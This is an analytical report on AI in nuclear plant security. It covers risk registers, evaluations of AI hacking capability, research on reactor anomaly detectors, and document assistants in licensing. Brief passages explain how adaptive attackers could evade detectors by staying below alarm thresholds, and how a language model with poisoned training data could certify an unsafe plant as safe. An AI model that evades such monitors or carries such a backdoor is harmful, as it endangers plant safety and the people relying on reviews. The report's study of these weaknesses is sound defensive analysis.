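Most of these methods can avoid estimating the threat, but a government that has to set priorities among floods, pandemics and sabotage must estimate it. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the UK government, explains its scales. For each risk, assessors describe a reasonable worst case, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They put its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The likelihood covers the next two years for attacks and the next five for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats change faster.

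*UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register listed cyberattack on civil nuclear sites separately from conventional attack, while the 2026 edition combines them under "malicious attack: civil nuclear". The combined rating doesn't show how likely a cyberattack is. Judging by one earlier version, the separate entry was not much more precise. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* page plots an average of several scenarios for attacks on infrastructure, so the nuclear scenario had no public score of its own.

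The scenario is also mild by nuclear standards. The plant operator EDF pointed out to Pashby that the register describes not a safety risk but a disruption while investigators confirm that safety systems are unaffected. The register's rating therefore does not measure the chance of an attack that damages a core. It does not measure threat alone either, because the likelihood covers the whole scenario, including the attacker's success. For comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a "moderate" impact for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. A threat could grow nearly fivefold within a band this wide without changing its score.

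The UK government writes that AI can automate cyberattacks and "lower the barrier for entry". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called it "highly likely" in its annual review that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (quoted in Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*). British intelligence bodies use "highly likely" for a probability of about 80% to 90%.

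This forecast covers a whole country, and its definition of infrastructure includes hospitals, banks and food suppliers. If it covered 1,000 organizations, all equally likely to be hit, an 85% chance of at least one attack would correspond to about 1.9 expected attacks, or about a 0.2% chance for each organization over the period. The chance for a nuclear plant could be well above or below that, because a plant may be a more attractive target than average or a better defended one.

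### What new models change

Tests of AI models give better evidence on attackers' tools. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The review combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

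The gain was less clear in finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. At 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, as companies began using Mythos Preview to check their own software. But spending on searching for flaws also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a code library that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. According to Epoch AI, the model's main improvements are that it raises fewer false alarms and is more accurate at identifying which flaws matter.

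The result closest to a power plant comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks for models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. One simulation, Cooling Tower, involves an industrial control system. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, any success is a real change, and models have improved since the spring.

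These tests measure skill at breaking into ordinary software, and none of them involved misleading a learned model in a plant. An attacker would usually need that skill first to reach the model's data, so an AI that makes networks easier to penetrate also makes any weakness in a plant's own AI easier to exploit.

AI probably helps some attackers much more than others. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of the NCSC said the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, about three-quarters of them believed to involve states, which already have skilled hackers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts. The participants generally expected AI to help most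 with choosing a target and planning, because a model can process more public information than a person could. They thought physical access would probably still be necessary to complete an attack on the highest-risk sites. Some questioned how much the newest models add, since sifting large amounts of data is an older ability. The project deliberately excluded the weaknesses of AI installed in plants.

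An analysis that assumes the attack succeeds, as in CCE or the first tier of the newer US rule, gives the same result however good attackers become, but ratings based on an attack's difficulty go out of date as attackers improve. In the slides on the Georgia Tech testbed, an attack could earn a low likelihood because it was complex and required inside knowledge, and the new models reduce that complexity. Those ratings date from 2023, and a plant relying on them would have to redo them, probably with each new generation of models.

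## How well do AI attack detectors work on reactor data?

Some of the AI proposed for nuclear plants is meant to detect attacks by monitoring plant data. If a detector misses an attack, staff may trust falsified readings, perhaps more than they would have without it. If it raises a false alarm, someone has to investigate, and in the worst case the operators shut the reactor down unnecessarily.

A needless shutdown is expensive. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), which uses 25 years of data from a French plant run by EDF, mentions lost generation, a delayed restart and specialist teams on site among the costs. Shutting down one of the plant's 900-megawatt reactors for two days would lose 43,200 megawatt-hours. But the anomaly in that study is debris clogging the water intake. No comparable record of attacks exists, so researchers have simulated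 them in data from much smaller facilities.

### The Argonne sodium loop

Argonne National Laboratory has a test facility called METL that pumps molten sodium through pipes and vessels at up to 650°C. Some reactor designs use sodium as a coolant instead of water. METL has pumps, sensors and controllers like those in a sodium-cooled reactor, but no nuclear fuel.

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of detector on 30 days of METL data. A detector that scores 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

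| Detector | What it looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Sudden changes in the statistics of a sensor's readings | 0.785 |
| LSTM, a neural network that remembers earlier readings | Readings that differ from its forecast | 0.636 |
| Dependency violation | Broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder, another neural network | Readings that it reproduces poorly | 0.580 |

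The winner relies on fairly simple statistics, while the two neural networks came second and last.

The researchers edited copies of recorded data instead of attacking a molten-sodium facility. This was safe and gave them the true readings for comparison. But no controller or operator could react to the false readings, so the data include the falsification but none of the physical changes that a real attack might cause.

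They describe 15 attack scenarios, such as sensor drift and replayed readings, each at five levels of severity. With four detectors, that makes 300 experiments. However, the same team's longer report, *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives exactly the same four averages for 12 scenarios and 243 experiments. Three more scenarios would almost certainly have changed at least one average, and the shorter paper refers to 12 scenarios in places. The 0.785 reported in both documents is therefore probably an average over 12 scenarios.

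Some of the attacks were also too small to matter. The mildest delay was 0.3 seconds, while the detectors received one reading every 30 seconds. Including such cases probably makes the detectors look worse than they are. But the choice of data helped the detectors. The team selected 214 of METL's 11,899 data points because those points were targets of the simulated attacks or related to them, and operators of a real plant would not know the targets in advance.

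More severe attacks were not reliably easier to detect. The researchers suggest that two kinds of attack became harder to detect as severity increased, with correlations of about −0.25 and −0.28 between severity and score. But with only about 20 runs per scenario, correlations that weak often appear by chance.

### What a score of 0.785 means

The score is the area under a curve, usually shortened to AUC. A detector gives each moment a suspicion rating and sounds an alarm if the rating passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more normal moments. The curve plots the share of attack moments caught against the share of normal moments flagged, for every possible threshold.

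The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a random attack moment gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. If three normal moments score 1, 2 and 4, and two attack moments score 3 and 5, the attack moment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.785 means the detector ranks about four pairs in five correctly.

The share of attacks the detector catches depends on the alarm threshold the plant chooses, so an AUC of 0.785 does not mean it catches four in five. The plant can tolerate only a low rate of false alarms. If the suspicion scores for normal and attack moments follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.785 puts their centers about 1.1 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of normal moments then catches about 30% of attack moments, and one that flags 0.1% catches only about 2%. Real scores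 may not follow bell curves, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for METL. A long attack gives the detector many chances to catch it. If the chance is 2% each minute and the minutes are independent, an hour-long attack would set off at least one alarm about 70% of the time.

Blakely and colleagues suggest that attacks with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 are detectable enough for automated responses. That seems much too optimistic, because AUC doesn't measure how often the system would respond when there is no attack. The team set the working threshold for the two neural networks at the 85th percentile of errors on training data, so it would flag about 15% of that data, all of which is normal. At one decision every 30 seconds, the same rate in operation would mean 432 false alarms a day.

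The average also hides complete failures, since individual runs scored anywhere from 0 to 1. For an attack called precision trust decay, which makes sensor readings less precise, change point detection sometimes scored below 0.5. The altered readings looked steadier than the genuine ones, so the detector rated normal operation as more suspicious than the attack.

### Simulator scores and plant scores

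*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) improved on this design by fixing the false-alarm rate at 0.1% before comparing detectors. It tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recorded data from a sodium facility. It applied the same disturbance recipes to both, scaled to each sensor's normal range.

At the second of four severity levels, the false readings stay within the fixed limits of an ordinary alarm, so it does not go off. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors caught every case for six of the seven kinds of disturbance, while the neural networks caught 89% or more for only two. On data from the real facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks again did worst.

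Detectors that ranked high on the simulator tended to rank high on the real data. A simulator can therefore help a plant choose which detectors to try, but it cannot predict how many attacks they will catch. The results from the real facility give reason to doubt near-perfect simulator scores, but they cannot supply a detection rate for a power plant, because neither process was a reactor.

### Purdue's trip-failure tests

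In *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (2024), a study for the NRC, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues tested detectors on data from PUR-1, the small Purdue reactor that later took part in the power-control test. They recorded 67 plant signals and 11 computer network signals between August 2022 and June 2023.

In the scenario, an operator presses the trip button but the reactor does not trip, because of either an attack or a malfunction. In some versions, false readings make the reactor appear to have shut down. In others, a denial-of-service attack slows communication by flooding the network with traffic. The combinations give 13 abnormal states and one normal state.

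The team tried five types of model and chose random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. They used one forest to flag abnormal plant data, another to detect a network flood, and a third to determine whether an abnormality came from false readings. They then tested the forests on attacks that resembled the training data and on a new combination, with false readings in two other channels.

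| Question | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plant state abnormal? | 6 of 1,252 cases missed, no false alarms | 361 of 1,540 cases missed, no false alarms |
| Is there a network flood? | No errors | No errors, after a correction |
| Are there false readings? | No errors | All 5,981 cases without false readings misclassified |

The first forest missed 23% of abnormal cases, up from 0.5%. The third output "false readings" every time, so its output was useless. Real attackers may use combinations that aren't in the training set, so the right-hand column is more relevant to a plant.

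Before the correction shown in the second row, the network model classified every unfamiliar attack as normal. One of its inputs was the temperature of a computer that had happened to run warmer while the team collected the normal data, so the model learned to treat a warm computer as a sign of normal operation. The researchers found the mistake because they could inspect the decision trees, which is a good argument for using simple models even where a neural network might score slightly higher.

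*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) presents its experiments as a demonstration on a "live" research reactor. The normal data came from a live reactor, and the network floods were real traffic. To represent a failed trip, however, the team changed the trip button's indicator in recordings of normal operation, and did not disable PUR-1's trip system.

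This weakens one of the main conclusions, that the system can distinguish attacks from other abnormal events. The recordings for a trip blocked by an attack and a trip blocked by a malfunction were identical except for their labels, so no detector could have distinguished them. The models separated data with false readings or a network flood from data without them. If a reactor failed to trip, an operator would still not know whether the cause was an attack or a broken relay.

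The team also removed stretches of data with significant irregularities before training. About 0.8% of the raw readings during operation were outliers, caused by events such as a bubble touching a temperature sensor. A detector in a plant would have to handle these outliers as they arrived.

Chatzidakis and colleagues assume that a model trained on one nuclear system will not transfer to another. Their results therefore support trying the approach at a power plant with new training data, but not installing their existing models there. They also note that nobody has established what performance would be acceptable at a nuclear plant.

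### Locating falsified signals

In a replay attack, staff see old, genuine readings in place of current ones. Mo and Sinopoli proved in 2009 that, for a linear system in steady operation, the alarm rate of a standard test on Kalman filter errors can return to normal during a replay, so the test can miss the attack. Adding a small, secret disturbance to the controls can expose the replay, but it makes control slightly worse.

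The Purdue group has tried machine-learning models that monitor the reactor without controlling it. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, trained a neural network on normal PUR-1 data to forecast reactor signals. When a reading differs too much from the forecast, a second method estimates how much each signal contributed to the difference, and fixed rules are then used to classify the cause as false data or an expected process anomaly. They report detection accuracy above 93%, with less than 1% false positives. They acknowledge that real attack data are too scarce to test properly how often such systems miss attacks.

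Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, trained an autoencoder on recordings of nine signals from 47 operating runs, each about an hour and a half long, and 24 rapid shutdowns. They then replaced one to six of the signals with earlier readings for 100 seconds during a shutdown, so that the reactor seemed to stay at power. The system correctly identified at least 95% of the falsified stretch of every signal.

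Knowing which sensors to distrust would help an operator more than a general warning. But three of the nine signals, which showed whether the control rods were moving, stayed genuine in every test. The method also compares each suspicious signal with how it should behave in a shutdown. It therefore needs some genuine signals and a well-understood event. A power plant has many such events, but the tests do not show how the method would handle an unexpected one.

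At the chosen threshold, the autoencoder also flagged about 3% of normal time steps, or about 24 seconds of an 800-second shutdown. The second stage can dismiss some of these flags, and errors are usually much smaller in steady operation, so applying the 3% rate to a whole year would be misleading.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector makes one decision a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the plant gets about 526 false alarms a year, or 10 a week. Suppose also that one real attack occurs every 10 years, and that the detector always catches it with one alarm. Then

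chance that an alarm is real = 0.1 / (0.1 + 525.6) ≈ 1 in 5,300

This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare enough, false alarms outnumber real ones even if the detector is very accurate. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more attacks, because catching every attack instead of half of them only improves the odds that an alarm is real from about 1 in 10,500 to 1 in 5,300.

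| False-alarm rate per decision | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,256 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 0.1% | 526 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 0.001% | 5 | 1 in 54 |
| 1 in 5.3 million | 0.1 | 1 in 2 |

One attack per decade is probably an overestimate for a single plant. Dahm and colleagues list seven publicly known cyber incidents at nuclear facilities worldwide from 2003 to 2016, and only Stuxnet involved false data. Governments and operators may know of others, but the true rate would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

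At these rates, an automatic shutdown after every alarm would make the security system a serious safety hazard. If one trip in a million leads to a core damage accident, as in the earlier illustration, 526 extra trips a year would add about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the annual core damage frequency, which is five times the NRC's benchmark for all causes combined.

An alarm is still evidence of an attack, because it raises the estimated probability that one started in a given minute roughly a thousandfold, from about 1 in 5.3 million. That justifies a simple check, such as comparing a reading with an independent sensor. Some alarms raised without an attack will also reveal a failing instrument. In practice, it is hard to keep people interested after several thousand alarms with no attack.

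Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but they would still greatly outnumber real attacks. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only once every 1,900 years. But a drifting sensor or a maintenance job can cause alarms for many minutes. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next minute, the 526 false alarms a year form about 53 episodes, and about 43 of those last at least three minutes. Operators would then have about 43 false alarms to investigate each year instead of 526.

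The existing tests are too short to establish the low false-alarm rates that a plant needs. The main Purdue test had no false alarms in 37,560 normal windows, each 20 seconds long, but the windows overlapped because they started one second apart. If they were consecutive, they covered about as much time as 1,878 separate windows. That is enough to show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.16%. At one decision every 20 seconds, the detector could still raise about 2,500 false alarms a year.

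### Larger plants and smarter attackers

A detector would have much more to learn at a power reactor than at these facilities. The 47 operating runs at PUR-1 total about 74 hours, while a power plant runs for well over a year between refuelings, with equipment wearing out and technicians replacing parts. The Argonne team warns that maintenance and changes to settings can look like attacks. The Purdue team also trained its models on a narrow range of attacks, with only three combinations of falsified signals.

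The attacks in these studies were scripted and did not adapt to the detector. The Purdue team explicitly assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the AI. Blakely considered attackers who understand the plant's physics, but not ones who can query the detector or optimize an attack to stay below its threshold. A capable attacker might do both, using methods like those that produce adversarial inputs for other learned models. The measured detection rates are therefore best read as results against an attacker who does not know the detector is there. The detector also gives attackers new targets, including its training data and every later update.

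A different measure could be more reliable against attackers who adapt. Dahm and colleagues define ε as the largest falsification that the detector misses, and ε_H as the smallest one that can do harm. If ε is smaller than ε_H, the detector catches every harmful falsification. For example, if a detector flags any temperature error above 2°C, and errors below 10°C are harmless, an attacker who knows the threshold still can't do harm undetected.

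This would be a more useful guarantee for a plant than a high detection score, but it is difficult to obtain. The detector has only its own estimate of the true temperature, which may also depend on falsified readings. Addressing the base-rate problem can also undermine the guarantee. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but if the plant raises it from 2°C to 12°C, an attacker can do harm without setting off the alarm.

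## What is the risk from AI that only informs people?

Software that answers questions and drafts documents is already used daily at US plants and is the most widely deployed kind of AI in the industry. Attack detectors for reactors, by contrast, are mostly research projects. A wrong answer from this software causes harm only if someone acts on it, so the risk depends on how many wrong answers people catch and whether they still catch them after a year of mostly right ones.

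### NIVA

Atomic Canyon, a California company, developed the document assistant NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. According to World Nuclear News, NIVA consists of two assistants. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other finds records of past plant events and lets the user ask about them. It searches by meaning, so a question about a "stuck" valve could turn up a report that a valve "failed to reposition". Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. Early users, including Constellation Energy, which has 21 reactors, tried the assistants for six months before the launch in August 2026.

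According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the tool is meant to help plant staff get through huge numbers of documents and make better-informed decisions. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in October that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI this year and that most had accepted (quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). That figure covers AI products in general, not just NIVA, and includes those of Nuclearn, another supplier, which says it has more than 65 US partners. NIVA is available to the whole fleet but may be in regular use at far fewer plants.

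IEEE Spectrum also wrote that the language models from both companies "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said that nobody wants a machine to make decisions that could affect operations and that people will stay involved for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

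The limit applies to what the software decides and controls, but people can still act on its answers in the plant. Two other Atomic Canyon products are closer to that work. Neutron, which the company first installed at California's Diablo Canyon plant, works with a station's own procedures, maintenance history and licensing documents. The other, a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA, is in development, with a pilot planned for late 2026. On Adelard's scale of autonomy, troubleshooting would probably count as advice rather than information, which makes it harder to check.

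NIVA's answers cite their source documents, according to iGrow News (2026). This is useful because a planner who saves two hours of searching can easily spend ten minutes reading the cited passages. But citations only help the planner check what the answer contains, not notice a requirement it left out.

### Drafting and reviewing license applications

AI also drafts the documents that regulators use to decide whether a reactor is safe. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a demonstration with the company Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories. Everstar's tool, Gordian, took a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, and converted it into part of an NRC license application. It produced 208 pages in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks, and listed information the application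 still needed. An expert checked the document for accuracy, omissions and consistency, and the department reported that the document showed "quality, rigor, and depth".

Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) calls this a proof of concept and notes that it covered one chapter. The comparison of one day with several weeks also leaves out the time for the expert's check, and the announcement doesn't give the number of errors. Even a low error rate matters in a document this long. If each page contained 10 statements that could be wrong, and 1% of them were, the draft would contain about 21 errors, and a reviewer who caught 90% of them would miss about two.

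Demand for such conversions may grow. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* that a rule from October 22 lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from government demonstration projects. Much of this material will presumably need rewriting for the NRC.

The NRC also uses AI. Its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said in June that AI was shortening reviews. The reduction is a matter of months, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. NRC slides list an internal tool called SimplifAI, delivered in 2025. Plans for 2026 include AI in licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews (the first check that an application is complete), and a pilot of AI agents.

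Reviewers are also under time pressure. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reports that an executive order gives the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on certain reactor applications. Reviewers can save time on searching and formatting without making the review worse, but they can also save time by checking less, and the length of a review isn't enough to tell which they did.

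### How a wrong answer reaches the plant

An invented case shows how a document assistant could affect a reactor that it has no connection to:

1. A maintenance planner asks what a job on a backup feedwater pump requires. The answer is correct except that it omits one step: reopening a valve that technicians close to isolate the pump.
2. The planner copies the steps into a work order. A supervisor reads it, finds nothing false in it and approves it.
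3. The technicians follow the work order exactly, and the valve stays closed.
4. The pump stands idle, as backup pumps normally do. Nobody notices the valve until the next test, or until the reactor trips and needs the water.

Something similar happened without any AI at Three Mile Island in 1979. Valves on the backup feedwater lines were closed when they should have been open, and the operators discovered this only eight minutes into the accident. Investigators concluded that the delay did not decide the outcome but added to the confusion in the control room.

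Other wrong answers show up at once. If the assistant gives the wrong part number, the part does not fit and the technician stops. The difference matters because the danger from a fault in standby equipment grows with the time it stays hidden:

share of time unavailable = errors per job × jobs per year × years until someone finds the error

If the pump has one job a year, one harmful error occurs per 1,000 jobs, and tests take place every three months, such errors make the pump unavailable 1/1,000 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/4,000 of the time. If staff found and fixed each error within eight hours, the fraction would be about 1 in 1.1 million, which is about 270 times smaller.

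The effect on the reactor depends on how many pumps share the error. In the accident sequence used earlier, each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100, two further defenses each fail one time in 10, and the reactor trips once a year. A valve closed on one pump then adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year to the core damage frequency. If the planner uses the same answer for both pumps and technicians service them in the same week, the increase is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times larger. (An assistant that serves the whole fleet could also give the same wrong answer at several plants.)

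These figures are pessimistic because plants normally run a pump after working on it and have a second person confirm the position of important valves. Either measure would catch most errors of this kind. The worst omission from a work order is therefore probably the check itself.

### What a human check is worth

The figure of one harmful error per 1,000 jobs can come from quite ordinary assumptions. If AI errs in 1% of its answers and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, then

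0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001

and 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets through. If reviewers get used to good answers and their catch rate falls to 50%, 5 in 1,000 get through. Assuming that each of these errors leaves both pumps isolated, the increase in core damage frequency goes from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The second figure is above the level at which the NRC normally stops considering a change to a plant's licensing basis, although the AI itself is no worse than before.

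Whether the plant should use the assistant depends on how well people do without it. Planners who search the documents themselves also miss things. If they miss a requirement in 3 jobs out of 1,000, the assistant is an improvement as long as reviewers catch more than 70% of its errors. If reviewers catch 90%, there are two-thirds fewer mistakes than when planners work alone, but if they catch only 50%, there are more.

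Making the model more accurate helps even if people become careless. If nobody checks a model that errs in 0.1% of answers, 1 in 1,000 answers is an uncaught error, the same rate as for the original model with good checking. Less vigilance can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a better model, but it cannot by itself push the rate of uncaught errors above the model's own error rate. It can, however, leave nobody able to notice when the model's error rate rises, for instance after a software update.

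### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper from July, applies the idea to the review of nuclear risk assessments and safety documents. Adam Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power. The paper distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it, as would happen with the missing valve step. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a planner uses a wrong pressure from the assistant even though the right one is printed on a drawing on the desk.

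Most of Stein's figures come from medicine:

| Task and type of AI | Effect on clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases, accurate AI | Up 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points |
| Same task, systematically biased AI | Down 11.3 points |
| Same task, biased AI with explanations | Down 9.1 points |
| Chest pain cases, GPT-4 | Up from 47% to 65% in one patient group and from 63% to 80% in another |
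| Reading heart traces, deliberately wrong output | Down from 57% to 48% |

In several other studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice. Expertise reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Stein writes that the harm from biased AI was more than three times the benefit from accurate AI, which is true of the 2.9-point gain but not of the 4.4-point one. Even so, the figures are fairly encouraging about average performance. If sound AI always adds 2.9 points and flawed AI always subtracts 11.3, clinicians would do better without the AI only if it were flawed more than about 20% of the time. Stein does not dispute the average benefit. The concern is that the average hides cases in which people do worse than they would have done alone, and in a nuclear plant a single such case could matter a great deal.

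Showing people the AI's explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points, a difference too small to rule out chance. Citations might work better because a reader can compare them with the original text, but this study did not test that.

People are also poor judges of how they will behave. In one set of flight simulator studies, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did when the alert came. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis blamed training and organizational culture more than individual crews, because operators had not learned to question the classification. Stein uses this case to show how human oversight can come to exist in name only.

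A license review takes months, which removes the time pressure that pilots and missile crews faced. It also has several layers, and reviewers have to write down their reasons. But Stein argues that slow work has its own risks. Reviewers may treat the lack of a software warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Staff may lose the skill to do the review by hand, and each person may assume somebody else has checked. Two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors independently miss 1 in 100 between them. If the second relies entirely on the first, they miss 1 in 10. An experiment that Stein cites found teams no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

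Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is limited, since few regulators have used AI this way for long. The medical studies mostly measured decisions that take minutes, and some used AI output that was deliberately made wrong. They show that a catch rate can be much lower than people expect, but they give no basis for choosing 50% rather than 80% for an NRC reviewer after two years. A decline in the catch rate over time is central to the argument and is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

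### Keeping reviewers alert

For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's output. This gives up much of the time saved by using AI, so Stein would not require it for everything. Stein also recommends visible statements of uncertainty, links from each finding to its evidence, regular exercises without AI, and a named person responsible for each judgment. Some experimental evidence supports naming a responsible person. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. The NRC already has guidance on how people and automation should share work, but Stein points out that it covers the plants the agency regulates, not the agency's own reviews.

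The most useful suggestion may be to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Supervisors cannot measure the catch rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Suppose a supervisor plants 20 errors and a reviewer must find at least 16 to pass. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will fail only about 4% of the time, and one whose rate has dropped to 50% will pass less than 1% of the time, so 20 planted errors are enough to detect the decline in the earlier example. The planted errors must resemble real ones, including omissions, and someone must make sure they are all removed before the document is used.

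Adelard recommends human-factors methods that help operators build "appropriate trust" in AI. Trust can be too low as well as too high. If planners working alone miss a requirement in 3 jobs out of 1,000, and an assistant that checks their work orders flags two of the three, acting on the flags reduces the misses to one, but planners who ignore the flags, perhaps after too many false ones, still miss all three. Measures against overreliance can cause this problem, because staff who constantly read that a tool may be wrong have a good excuse to dismiss it.

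Adelard also expects that people may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognize an AI's faults from their symptoms. But a line missing from a work order produces no symptom, so someone reading the order may not notice the omission. Regulators require robust verification in region three, where a tool's errors could be serious but a person has time to check. Omissions like this make that requirement harder to meet than it sounds.

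### The AI Now critique

Guerra and Khlaaf object to any use of language models in nuclear licensing. They wrote their critique in late 2025 for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. It starts from the purpose of a license application, which is to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and can control them. British principles require an operator to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". An engineer who works out why a cooling system is adequate also learns where it might not be, and may not learn this by approving a generated explanation.

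They illustrate this with a Microsoft presentation in which a user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's license renewal application. They argue that anyone qualified to work on the application would already understand the image.

Their second argument is that a model can write text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors and omissions, which automation bias makes hard for even experts to find. They think reviewing such text properly would probably take longer than writing it. They also cite a 2025 literature review by two NASA researchers, who found no study of how automating safety arguments affects the people supervising the work and warned that this automation might "set the human up to fail".

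Security is another concern. An attacker who poisoned a model's training data could make it produce documents that present an unsafe plant as safe. Models with access to sensitive designs could also leak information useful for making nuclear weapons.

Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence includes a test in which models from 2024 answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, and a study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. Both results are too old to show much about current models, and answering short factual questions is not much like drafting from supplied documents. The argument about understanding does not depend on these results, because it would still hold for a model that made no mistakes if the engineers who signed its documents could not explain them.

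That argument is stronger for some uses than for others. In the Everstar demonstration, the safety analysis already existed, and the AI rearranged it to fit another regulator's format. Engineers lose little understanding if they no longer do that by hand, though they might have noticed a gap while doing it. A model that writes the original analysis would replace much more of their thinking. Guerra and Khlaaf go too far when they say that AI cannot support the aims of licensing at all, because a tool that lists missing information, as Gordian did, can direct engineers to the questions they need to consider.

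Developers and agencies mostly answer such concerns by pointing to the human experts involved. The Department of Energy says that in its approach, "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". It adds that Gordian uses physics and engineering tools, so its output is "computed and verified, not inferred". The team also plans to add a second AI agent to compare drafts with NRC guidance, and a scoring system to grade confidence in the results. Idaho National Laboratory was more cautious about a similar project with Microsoft, calling it "early research to evaluate the applicability" of generative AI to licensing. The laboratory is also working with Atomic Canyon on benchmarks for nuclear AI tools, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*.

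Physics tools should reduce calculation errors, but they help less with a requirement that nobody thought to include. A second AI agent could catch such omissions if it does not tend to miss the same things as the first. The promise that experts will validate the output is the weakest part of the reply, because Guerra and Khlaaf already assume expert review and doubt that it will find the errors. Answering them would require measuring what share of the errors reviewers catch and how long the checking takes. If a team can carefully check the 208 pages in much less than four weeks, then Guerra and Khlaaf are wrong that checking takes more labor than the AI saves, at least for this kind of document.

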